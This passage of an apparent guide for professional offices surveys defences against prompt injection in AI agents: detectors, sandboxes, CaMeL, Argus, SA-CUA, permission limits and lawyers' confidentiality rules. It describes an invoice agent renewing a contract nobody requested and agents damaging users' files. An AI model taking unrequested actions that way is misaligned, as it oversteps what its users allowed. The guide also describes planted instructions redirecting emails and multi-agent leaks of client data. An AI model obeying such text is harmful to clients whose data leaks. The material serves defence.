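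In Claude Code, the action detector doesn't check ordinary edits to files in the project folder, because programmers can review and undo them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of each file. This exemption could matter a great deal in an accountant's office, where a folder of spreadsheets may have no similar safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company decided in October to make auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. If Cowork treats an attached folder as Claude Code treats a project, the detector would not check a changed figure in a client's accounts.

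Some detectors perform much worse. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of DataSentinel, which withholds documents that look malicious. An agent running GPT-5.1 withstood 22.2% of the attacks with DataSentinel and 2.7% without it. DataSentinel also raised false alarms in 20.9% of harmless runs, though the agent still finished those tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences.

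### Sandboxes

A sandbox checks each attempt by a program to open a file or contact a network address against set limits, then allows or blocks it. The wording of a planted instruction doesn't affect this check. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic gave Cowork a stronger boundary than Claude Code because Cowork's users are less likely to be able to judge whether a command is safe.

When Cowork runs locally, the virtual machine isolates only the commands and code that Claude runs. Anthropic explains that Claude reads and edits files in connected folders, and fetches web pages, outside the virtual machine. A permission system in the app controls those actions. A professional who hears that Cowork "runs in a sandbox" could easily assume that the sandbox also covers its edits to client files.

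The main burden of a sandbox is upkeep, since each new capability needs configuring. Anything that needs the network opens a gap in the isolation. A sandbox also does not protect files inside the permitted folder, and data can leak through an approved service, as happened with Cowork in January.

An agent's clicks on the screen and in the browser are harder to confine. Anthropic strongly advises against using Cowork to manage sensitive information in a browser, whether Chrome or the one built into its desktop app. Many practices keep their client records in web-based software, so this advice rules out much of what they might want an agent to do.

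### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests. OpenAI launched it for large organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal and small-business accounts in June, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). With the setting on, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The setting also turns off agent mode and the Deep Research feature, and stops ChatGPT from fetching images from the web or downloading files to analyse.

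The setting removes these tools outright, so it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Willison (2026) welcomed it for this reason, since it cuts off the outward channel in his lethal trifecta. When it is on, search results are stale or missing and the agent features are unavailable. It therefore suits a lawyer who wants to ask questions about a confidential document better than one who wants an agent to work through a folder.

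The current documentation, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists several gaps:

- It doesn't affect network access in Codex.
- In workspaces with an administrator, it doesn't automatically switch off connected apps, so an email connector may still be able to send messages.
- It leaves memory and file uploads as they were.
- On personal and small-business accounts, the user can turn it off for a single chat.

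In February, OpenAI said most users didn't need Lockdown Mode. Its documentation now describes the setting as one for people and organisations that handle sensitive data and want stricter protection, which could include any practice with confidential client files.

### Approval prompts

An approval prompt shows the user a proposed action and waits for a yes or no. The user does all the checking, so the prompt works only if the user reads and understands it.

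Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the actions are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, which suggests they look more carefully at a whole plan than at one more command.

In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

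Human review would have added little to the detector in this experiment. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89% to just under 90%. However, Anthropic published the study to support making auto mode the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a solicitor may take more care over a real client's file. On the other hand, an email to a lookalike address is harder to spot than the command in the study, which was meant to be obvious. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

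*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed all actions without prompts, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A short, routine-looking command can run a script whose contents never appear in the prompt, so even an attentive user may not be able to judge it.

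*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how busy or tired they are. The study recommends making important actions easier to review without constantly interrupting the user. This evidence comes mostly from people who use agents for programming, who should be better able to judge a command than most users, such as a bookkeeper shown the same prompt.

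### CaMeL: a plan fixed in advance

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, writes the plan for a task before the agent reads any untrusted content, and it doesn't rely on a model to notice an attack. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to send someone a document he asked for at a meeting. An accountant might make a similar request: "Send Mr Okafor the tax return he asked for at our last meeting. His email address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes."

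1. A planning model reads the accountant's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that will open the notes, find the document's name and the address, fetch the document and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It opens the notes and labels their contents.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and picks out the document's name and the address. Both keep labels showing that they came from the notes.
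4. The interpreter fetches the document, which has labels of its own.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a policy to the tool call and the labels. For example, the policy might allow email only to addresses in the accountant's contacts, and ask the accountant about any other.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), a follow-up to CaMeL, describes the labels as recording where a value came from and who may read it. The policy allows or denies the call based on these labels.

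If someone plants an instruction in the notes to email the whole client folder to a stranger, it has no effect, because the program has no such step and the model that read the instruction can't call tools. The planted text may still make that model return a false address. Willison's earlier design, which also used two models, had this weakness. In CaMeL, the policy stops the email because the address isn't in the accountant's contacts.

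The text might instead name another client's tax return. If that file's label doesn't list Mr Okafor as a permitted reader, the policy can refuse to send it to him. But if the text replaces this year's return with last year's, he will get the wrong one, because he is allowed to read both and the labels only restrict where data can go.

The design could also help with confidentiality in general. The planning model never sees the notes or the tax return, and the second model can be smaller, so it could run on the accountant's own computer. The company that supplies the planning model would then receive the request but not the client's documents.

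### What CaMeL costs

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied it to each agent in a team and tested five models on 112 professional tasks. Completion rates fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Kashyap and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced GPT-5.1's completion rate from 98.4% to 77.0%.

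*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, reports the worst result for CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, which may have affected its score.

Some of CaMeL's drawbacks arise because its planning model has to write the program before any tool results exist, whereas an ordinary agent can look at a result and then decide how to use it. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to supply a description of what every tool returns.

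Results also depend on whether the policies are turned on. Peters-Gill and colleagues left them off, so their agents had fixed plans but no check on where data went. The 13.4-point loss therefore comes from the fixed plan alone, which wouldn't have caught the false address in the accountant's notes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests with and without policies. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. Turning them on let CaMeL block every attack, but it completed far fewer tasks.

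Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If the policies are strict, the agent will often ask the user to approve unfamiliar addresses, and approval fatigue returns. Willison notes that CaMeL's developers say prompt injection isn't fully solved.

Fixed plans work badly when the user wants the agent to follow a document, because the plan then has to come from untrusted text. This happens, for example, when an accountant asks the agent to do what a letter from the tax authority says. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds that several independent designs struggle with this kind of task, and treats it as a limit of the whole approach. The problem extends beyond CaMeL. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on a range of defences succeeded far more often when the user let the document determine the action instead of naming one.

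Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a set of related designs from 11 researchers. Each similarly trades the agent's ability to carry out arbitrary tasks for resistance to attack.

### Screens and teams of agents

An agent that works through the screen usually looks at each new screenshot before deciding what to click, which a fixed plan doesn't allow. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planning model write out in advance what to do in each situation the agent might meet. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in an earlier test without screens. Agents using these plans kept up to 57% of the performance of the best unprotected ones.

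Planted text couldn't add a step to these plans, but a deceptive screen could still influence which branch the agent took. The agent might click an advertisement that looks like a routine pop-up. Labels are little help here because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check, and could log the user in or delete a record depending on what is under the pointer.

Teams of agents have a different weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent included the text in its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. The third agent sent the summary as asked, but also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

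Their remedy passes instructions and data between agents separately, so the receiving agent's planning model gets only the instructions. In a larger test, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the remedy. On the 112 professional tasks, the remedy reduced completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

Handoffs between agents matter for office products because Cowork may split a large job among sub-agents. In Claude Code's auto mode, an action detector reviews the main agent's instructions to a sub-agent before the sub-agent starts work. Anthropic checks them because they look to the sub-agent like the user's own.

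### Checks in the operating system

In November 2026, Kashyap and colleagues proposed Argus, which monitors an agent from the kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent has to go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection on the computer, even when it is following a planted instruction.

Argus works out which files and addresses the user's typed request covers, and whether the agent may read, change or delete each file. It then monitors the agent and every program the agent starts. It pauses four kinds of action until it has checked them: sending data over the network, changing files outside the working folder, deleting files that existed before the session, and interfering with other programs. If the request or the administrator's settings don't clearly cover an action, a separate language model judges whether the action fits the request.

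When Argus rejects an action, it stops only the program responsible, so the agent can try another way. It also tracks which programs have handled sensitive files. Those programs must pass a further check before sending data, even to an approved site, which is a sensible response to leaks through approved services. However, client files count as sensitive only if an administrator lists them.

The researchers ran each of 126 attack scenarios five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once. Argus raised no false alarms with GPT-5.1 or Opus 4.7.

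| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | With Argus | False alarms | Tasks completed with Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0.0% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% | 97.6% |

Argus barely reduced the number of completed tasks, but more than a quarter of attacks still succeeded against three of the four models. It worked best against attempts to run hostile commands or steal passwords. It was weakest when the planted text was in the sources a professional's agent reads most (files, search results and web pages), where the harmful actions resembled normal work. In those tests, the same three models withstood only 20% to 46.7% of attacks.

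Argus doesn't protect against false content in a file the user asked the agent to edit, because the agent has permission to make the change. It also runs on Linux, while most offices use Windows or Macs. The researchers tested it with a programming agent, so its results could differ with office software.

### A partly hidden screen

In October 2026, Seip and colleagues proposed SA-CUA, which hides untrusted parts of the screen from the planning model, which decides what the agent does. It starts with the whole screen masked and reveals only what outsiders can't alter, such as menus and toolbars. Its rules for what to reveal come from the accessibility tree, the description of on-screen elements that screen readers use. The planning model can click and type only in the areas it can see.

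A second model sees the full screen and extracts values, such as an email address, that stay hidden from the planning model. Before the agent can use a value in an important action, the software must confirm it against a trusted source, such as the user's contact book. The untrusted value can't influence which source is used or how the comparison is made, so an attacker can make the check fail but can't use persuasive text to get a false address accepted. If a request is too vague to allow such checks, SA-CUA asks the user to be more specific.

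The table shows the results with GPT-5.6 Luna as the planning model. In the attack test, the planted text was mixed with material the agent needed for its task.

| Test | Unprotected agent | CaMeL for screens | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded (65 tasks) | 38.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed under those attacks | 98.5% | 27.7% | 81.5% |
| Ordinary computer tasks completed (36 tasks) | 58.3% | 8.3% | 38.9% |
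| Ordinary web tasks completed (99 tasks) | 91.9% | 19.2% | 49.5% |

SA-CUA is far more useful than the screen version of CaMeL, but it completed only about half of the ordinary web tasks, partly because it hides too much trusted content. In a separate test with Luna writing the rules, it masked 61.8% of the trusted elements, though it left no untrusted free text visible. On the tasks it completed, it used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times as many when the system could reuse earlier processing.

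Some values cannot be checked against a trusted source. If a user asks for a laptop in a particular condition, the only evidence may be the seller's description. The design prevents outsiders from controlling the agent, but it does not guarantee confidentiality. Seip and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could still disclose private information on its own, for instance in a public post.

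## Permission limits on the computer and its connections

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task needs. An accountant who wants an agent to sort one client's receipts would give it the folder of receipts but no email connector or signed-in browser. This limits what a hijacked agent can do, even if nobody notices the attack, but it doesn't make the model harder to fool.

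OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security staff, offers terms for judging an agent's access. The "reachable surface" is everything the agent can read, change or contact. The "maximum completed effect" is the most serious thing it can finish before someone or something else has to make a decision. An agent that reads a client's whole file and drafts a letter has a broad reachable surface, but it can't complete much if only the solicitor can send the letter.

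Permissions often allow more than the task requires. In one of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The agent may be allowed to pay that supplier that amount, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. This can happen without an attacker, but planted text could exploit the same gap.

According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), an agent's privileges should also be "granular, specific and time bound". The time limit is easy to forget, but an agent has no use in June for a folder the accountant attached for a January tax return.

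### One working folder

Restricting an agent to one folder keeps it away from other clients' files, as long as the restriction holds. It doesn't protect the files inside that folder, and the document containing the injected instructions is often in the same folder.

Suppose a solicitor gives the agent access to the folder for one lawsuit. The folder contains the opponent's disclosure documents and the solicitor's own advice on what the client should settle for. The agent has to open the disclosure documents to do its job, and it also has permission to open the advice. If one of the opponent's documents contains planted text, the agent that reads it can already reach the advice, the most sensitive file in the case. The folder limit does not prevent this, because it only checks whether a file is inside the folder.

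It helps to separate files by who wrote them as well as by client. The solicitor could keep the opponent's documents in their own folder and attach only that folder when asking for a summary. Planted text could still distort the summary, but the agent would have no advice to leak. The solicitor should also treat the summary as untrusted, because it may repeat some of the planted text. However, the agent can't then compare the opponent's documents with the client's own account, which may be why the solicitor wanted to use it.

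A folder on the computer may also sync with OneDrive, Dropbox or iCloud Drive. A separate program then copies every change to the cloud, and from there to other computers and to anyone who has access to the folder. If the agent changes a figure in a file, the figure soon changes on a colleague's computer too. If an outsider has access to the folder, they also receive any file the agent saves there. Blocking the agent's own network access doesn't prevent this, because the sync program sends the files.

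Keeping the working folder outside any synced location avoids both problems. But many sync services keep earlier versions of files, which may be the easiest way to recover a file that an agent has overwritten. A practice that stops syncing the folder needs another backup.

### Read-only access

An agent with read-only access can't alter or delete the original files, but it can still misrepresent them, and it can leak them if it has a way to send data out. Read-only access is enough for a therapist who wants an overview of a year's session notes. For tasks that produce new documents, the agent can have read-only access to the source files and write access to an empty folder.

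Apple's new folder permissions for the Mac have no read-only option. The software developer Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, considers this an omission and would be more comfortable sharing data with an app that couldn't damage it. He worries less about apps reading his files because his firewall program, Little Snitch, blocks most apps from the network.

Where read-only access isn't available, a user can give the agent a copy of the files. The originals stay intact, and the user can compare them with the copy to find any changes. This does not prevent a leak, because the copy contains the same confidential information.

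### A separate account or computer

An agent that runs under its own user account doesn't automatically get access to the main user's documents, saved passwords or signed-in browser. The operating system enforces the separation, as it does between two people who share a computer. A separate account also makes a suspected attack easier to investigate. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that work done under an agent account can be clearly distinguished from the user's own.

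Microsoft notes that, despite the separation, agent accounts can open any folder that all signed-in users can open. If someone gave every account access to the office's client folder, the agent's new account can read it too.

Running the agent on a separate computer gives stronger protection, because a flaw like the one that let Claude Cowork read and write files all over a Mac would expose only the files on the separate computer. But this advantage largely disappears when someone signs in to the office's email or cloud storage there, because the agent may then reach the client files through those services.

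### Network access and connectors

Restricting an agent's network access makes files harder to steal, but it doesn't stop the agent from changing figures, deleting records or slanting summaries, none of which requires a connection. The restriction is also rarely complete, because an agent that uses a cloud model has to contact the model's vendor. Cowork's January leak went out by that route.

Each connector can add a source of untrusted content, a way to send data out, or both. An email connector adds both, so disconnecting it is one of the most effective changes a user can make. This helps much less if the agent can also use a browser signed in to the same mailbox, and it has no effect on malicious documents already on the computer.

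If the office needs a connector, it can often limit what the connector does. OpenAI warns that approving a familiar service is different from approving every action it offers, since searching records and sending them to outsiders carry different risks. It advises companies to test permissions in combination, because access to sensitive data and the ability to send messages may each be acceptable alone but together create a way to disclose the data. An agent that can run commands with unrestricted network access can bypass other controls altogether.

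These limits can also change after someone sets them. OpenAI points out that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write, and it recommends keeping new actions switched off until someone reviews them. A large company can assign that review to its security team, but a three-person practice probably won't notice the update.

### No power to send or delete

Many office tasks work well if the agent drafts a message and a person sends it. A hijacked agent then can't email a client's file on its own. However, OpenAI notes that approval before sending doesn't undo the agent's reading of a sensitive record or prevent disclosure by another permitted route, such as a web request. The person may also send the draft without noticing a wrong figure or an unfamiliar address.

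Denying the agent permission to delete files prevents the simplest way of losing them, but doesn't prevent overwriting. A backup that the agent can't reach protects against both, if someone notices the loss before the backup system deletes the older version.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Few tasks allow a user to apply every one of these limits. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October 2025, offers a way to choose among them. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta argues, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

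- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state (meaning alter something, such as a file or a setting) or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should be supervised by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check.

Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but C is broader than the trifecta's third condition. That condition covers only communication, because the trifecta is about theft. C also covers an agent that can alter or delete a file, even if it cannot send anything.

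Suppose a bookkeeper's agent reads invoices that suppliers email (A), opens a client's ledger (B), and enters payments and sends replies to suppliers (C). The bookkeeper can remove any one of these three properties.

- Without A, the agent works only on material from sources the bookkeeper trusts, such as records exported from the client's own accounting system. It can no longer process most suppliers' invoices.
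- Without B, the agent reads the invoices and queries errors with suppliers, but it can't open the ledger or any other client data.
- Without C, the agent reads the invoices and the ledger and suggests entries. The bookkeeper makes the payments and sends the replies.

The last choice probably suits most offices, because it keeps the time-consuming part of the job automated. But Meta acknowledges that following the rule doesn't prevent false information in an agent's answers, which it classes as a "lower consequence" outcome. That outcome could still be serious for a bookkeeper. Planted text in an invoice could make the agent suggest the attacker's bank details, and a bookkeeper who then enters them by hand could end up paying a thief.

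Keeping untrusted input away from the agent depends on correctly identifying who can be trusted. In Meta's example, an email agent reads messages only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. But an honest client may still forward a hostile attachment, or a criminal may have taken over the client's mailbox.

The rule also applies to one session at a time. Meta treats a session with a fresh context as a new start, but planted text can persist in an agent's memory or saved files. An agent that browses the web on Monday without access to client data may therefore carry an attacker's instruction into Tuesday's work on the ledger. The Tuesday session lacks property A only if its memory and files are also free of untrusted text.

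Meta allows an agent to change its permissions partway through a session. It might research a question on the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens private records. The change has to be one-way because the web text is still in the agent's context. A financial adviser could let the agent collect public information about funds, then disconnect it before it opens a client's portfolio.

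The largest difficulty is that much professional work needs all three properties. A solicitor's agent that edits a contract reads the other side's wording, has the client's file open and changes a document. The rule then requires supervision, which usually means approval prompts, and people tend to approve those too readily. Meta accepts that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and says the rule should supplement least privilege, not replace it.

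### Full Disk Access on the Mac

The operating system can enforce some of these limits whatever the agent's own settings are. On a Mac, users can decide which apps may open their Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, as Apple's *Control access to files and folders on Mac* explains. A permission called Full Disk Access lets an app largely bypass these protections. Backup programs need it because they copy everything, but other apps can ask for it too.

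People may grant Full Disk Access more widely than they realise. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) says that adding an app to the Full Disk Access list is usually the simplest fix when the app has trouble opening files, but warns that this can leave many apps with access they don't need. Tools started from Terminal, the Mac's command window, usually take on its permissions, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025). If someone gave Terminal Full Disk Access years ago, an agent started there today will usually have it too.

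In early October 2026, Apple announced that it would add controls to Full Disk Access. *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Apple's warning that some apps' use of this permission could expose people's files, correspondence and browsing history without their fully understanding the risk. Apple said that more capable and autonomous agents would increase the danger, and that access to a communication app can also compromise the privacy of the people the user writes to. For a therapist or lawyer, those people include clients, who have no say in which permissions the practice grants. Apple didn't give a release date or explain how the controls would work.

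The details came on 16 November with the second beta, or test version, of macOS 27.3. When a user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default button is now "Choose Folders", as Tsai describes. To grant full access, the user has to choose "Bypass System Protections", confirm each type of data separately and enter a password. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that users can make an app ask each time it needs access.

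Apple also changed the permission that lets one app control others. Hackett (2026) reports in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* that a single switch in macOS 27.2 allows an app to read and send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other app. The 27.3 beta splits this permission into "Accessibility", for assistive technology, and "System & App Protection Override", for automation. With the override, the user can choose which apps the agent may control, so a lawyer could let it use Mail but not Messages.

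A new indicator in the menu bar shows when an app is using the override to control another. Pogorelec reports that some early testers complained that they couldn't dismiss it. A permanent indicator is useful to a user who has left an agent working, but it doesn't show whether an attacker is directing the agent. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, mentions a command that apparently turns the indicator off.

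Under the changes in beta 2, apps couldn't tell the system which folders they needed or find out which ones the user had chosen, so each developer would have to explain the steps to users. Tsai quotes Apple's advice that anyone unsure which folders to choose should contact the app's developer. A developer who wants the app to work without complaints has little reason to recommend the narrowest choice.

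Apple addressed part of this in the third beta of macOS 27.3. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 4 December 2026) describes a "Private Folders" option that lets an app request specific sensitive folders instead of Full Disk Access. The request also shows how many emails or messages the app could read, according to *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access to Specific Private Folders* (Levytam, 2026). An accountant who sees that an app could read 40,000 emails may think harder about granting access than one who sees only a folder name.

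macOS 27.3 was still in beta in the first week of December 2026, so its controls may change before release. They also apply only to new requests. Apple's notice to developers, which Tsai quotes, confirms that every permission users have already granted will remain in effect. Someone who gave an agent Full Disk Access in the summer will therefore keep the old arrangement after the update unless they go to Privacy & Security settings and withdraw it. That list doesn't include everything either. Viticci notes that Apple's own Siri AI has comparable access but doesn't appear there or go through the same prompts.

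Even the narrowest of these permissions gives an app access to an entire location, such as the Documents folder. If a user grants it so that an agent can work on one client's accounts, macOS doesn't stop the agent from opening another client's accounts in the same folder.

### Agent settings in Windows

Microsoft gives an agent its own account and workspace. The setting, called "Experimental agentic features", is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. Microsoft warns that, once on, it applies to everyone who uses the computer. In a small office where one person manages the computers, that person's decision affects colleagues who may not know about it.

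An agent in the workspace can ask for access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The access covers both reading and writing. In preview versions of Windows from December 2025, the user can choose one of three options for each agent:

- "Allow always" gives the agent access to the folders whenever it needs them.
- "Ask every time" makes Windows request permission.
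- "Never allow" refuses access.

By default, Windows requires the user's consent before AI agents can access personal files. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) reports that Microsoft's earlier documentation was unclear on this point.

The choice appears to cover all six folders together. An adviser who wants an agent to tidy Downloads, where untrusted files tend to collect, would then have to give it access to Documents as well, and a folder limit fails when the agent can reach both. Microsoft also notes that users may have redirected these folders to another location. If Documents is in OneDrive, as it is on many office computers, the agent's changes will sync.

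Microsoft designed these settings for agents that run in the workspace, such as Copilot Actions. They don't restrict an agent that runs as an ordinary program in the user's own session. In June, Microsoft (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers for developers of such agents. The developer defines what the agent may do, and Windows enforces those limits while the agent runs. Microsoft wants agents to do useful work without the full authority of the user's session. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* lists filters for local files and network access among the available controls.

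The containers became generally available on Windows 11 in October, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026). But a professional can't assume that an agent uses them, because that depends on its developer. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft plans to let organisations manage the containers "soon" through Intune, its system for administering office computers. Until then, a practice can ask the agent's vendor whether it uses the containers and which folders and sites the agent can access.

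Microsoft also plans to bring per-app permissions to all Windows 11 software, according to TechRadar's *Huge changes are coming to Windows 11 privacy*. That would make Windows more like macOS, where even an ordinary app needs permission to open certain folders.

### Models that run locally

Some professionals consider running a model on their own computer so that client files never reach an AI company. This can work, but it doesn't prevent prompt injection, because a local model still reads its instructions and the documents as one sequence of tokens. Meta calls prompt injection an unsolved weakness in all large language models.

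A local model may be easier to hijack than a cloud model. Models that run on office hardware are usually smaller than the best cloud models, and in tests, some models small enough for a powerful desktop computer mistook document text for a user's words. A user who assembles a local system also has to add any detectors and permission checks that a commercial product would include.

An agent described as "local" may run only partly on the office computer. OpenAI explains that the software around the model may run there while sending prompts and file contents to a model elsewhere, and that this software doesn't by itself isolate the agent from the rest of the computer. A buyer therefore needs to know where the model and the software each run, and what the software can open.

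One security advantage of a fully local model is that it can work offline. If a therapist has it summarise session notes on a disconnected computer, planted text cannot make it send the notes to anyone right away. The protection ends if the computer goes back online while the agent is still running, or if a sync program later uploads what the agent saved. Even offline, a hijacked agent with write access can change or delete the notes.

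## Lawyers: confidentiality, supervision and privilege

If a hijacked agent leaks a client's file, the lawyer may face professional discipline, and the client may lose the right to keep the file out of evidence. Different rules govern these outcomes, but both depend heavily on the precautions the lawyer took before the leak.

### Confidentiality and privilege

Most US states base their conduct rules for lawyers on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation. Rule 1.6(a) forbids a lawyer to reveal information relating to a client's case unless the client gives informed consent, permission is implied by the work, or a listed exception applies. This duty of confidentiality covers information from any source and continues after the case ends.

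Attorney-client privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a client refuse to give certain communications to a court or an opponent. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York listed its three conditions (Rakoff, 2026). The communication must be between a client and a lawyer, the parties must have meant to keep it confidential and done so, and its purpose must be to obtain or provide legal advice. The related work product doctrine gives qualified protection to material that a lawyer, or someone acting at the lawyer's request, prepares for litigation.

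A lawyer must keep a client's bank statement confidential, but an opponent can often obtain it through the court because it isn't a request for legal advice. A letter advising the client on what settlement to accept is both confidential and privileged. If an agent leaks the letter, the lawyer has to consider the rules on both confidentiality and privilege.

### The rules that apply to an agent

Four of the Model Rules matter most here:

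- Rule 1.1 requires competence. The ABA's comments extend this to the benefits and risks of relevant technology, so a lawyer who gives an agent client files should know that a document can give the agent orders.
- Rule 1.6(c) requires "reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorised access to client information, and to prevent its inadvertent or unauthorised disclosure.
- Rule 5.1 requires partners and managers to make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that keep the firm's lawyers within the rules. A firm with no policy on agents leaves each lawyer to decide which folders and connectors an agent gets.
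- Rule 5.3 covers help from nonlawyers. As Teicher (2026), in *Hook, Line, and Stinker*, explains, a supervising lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that a nonlawyer's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own obligations.

The drafters of Rule 5.3 had people and companies in mind, so the rule fits an agent awkwardly. LLRX, an online law and technology journal, still expects courts and disciplinary bodies to apply the same principles to agents. The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) applies the rule mainly to the company that supplies the software. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) notes that Oregon didn't treat the agent as an "assistant". California's bar bases the duty to supervise agents on Rule 1.1, which covers competence. In a footnote to the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance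 for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its ethics committee says that competence requires a lawyer to supervise "technological agents".

What a lawyer checks depends on whether they are supervising the vendor or the agent. Supervising a vendor means checking its references, security policies and confidentiality terms, as Oregon suggests. A vendor can pass all of those checks and still sell an agent that follows a planted instruction. Checking what the agent can open and send, and what it has done, addresses the risk of prompt injection much more directly.

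### What counts as reasonable efforts

A leak does not automatically break Rule 1.6(c). Comment 18 to the rule, which ALFA International reproduces, states that unauthorised access or disclosure is not a violation of that paragraph if the lawyer made reasonable efforts to prevent it. The comment lists five factors for judging those efforts:

- how sensitive the information is
- how likely disclosure is without further safeguards
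- what the safeguards would cost
- how difficult they would be to put in place
- how far they would hamper the lawyer's work for clients

The list isn't exhaustive, and a client can demand stricter measures or give informed consent to weaker ones.

Suppose an agent with a live email connector is summarising an opponent's documents in a folder that also holds the lawyer's settlement advice, and planted text makes it email the advice to a stranger. The lawyer would struggle to defend this arrangement, because the advice is extremely sensitive, and moving it elsewhere and disconnecting the email would have taken minutes, cost nothing and barely affected the summary. A lawyer who had taken both steps, but lost a less sensitive file through an unreported flaw, would have a much better case.

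The likelihood of disclosure is the hardest factor to estimate. LLRX puts the chance of at least one successful attack at 63%, but that figure assumes 10,000 attacks, far more than most practices would receive. Still, a lawyer can no longer easily call the risk unforeseeable. Anthropic itself warns users about prompt injection, and LLRX quotes advice from the Five Eyes countries' cybersecurity agencies to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to start them on low-risk tasks.

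Under Rule 1.6(c), two lawyers can suffer the same leak and only one of them be at fault. LLRX's claim that the duty of confidentiality "focuses on the result, not the mechanism" is therefore wrong as a description of the rule, although the harm to the client is the same whether the cause was an invoice containing a prompt injection or a careless email. Earlier in the article, LLRX gives a better test, which is whether the lawyer reasonably assessed the risk, limited the agent's authority, configured and monitored the system responsibly, and responded properly once the problem was discovered.

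The best argument for LLRX's wording is that Rule 1.6(a) says a lawyer "shall not reveal" client information and doesn't mention reasonable efforts. Someone could argue that an agent acting with the lawyer's permissions reveals information on the lawyer's behalf. But the American Bar Association has not treated hacking that way. Its *Formal Opinion 483* (2018), on data breaches, judges lawyers by their efforts. According to PubKGroup, the opinion accepts that an intruder may go undetected "despite reasonable or even extraordinary efforts by the lawyer" without any ethical violation. A hijacked agent is more like an intruder than like a lawyer who chooses to disclose information.

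### Guidance from the bars

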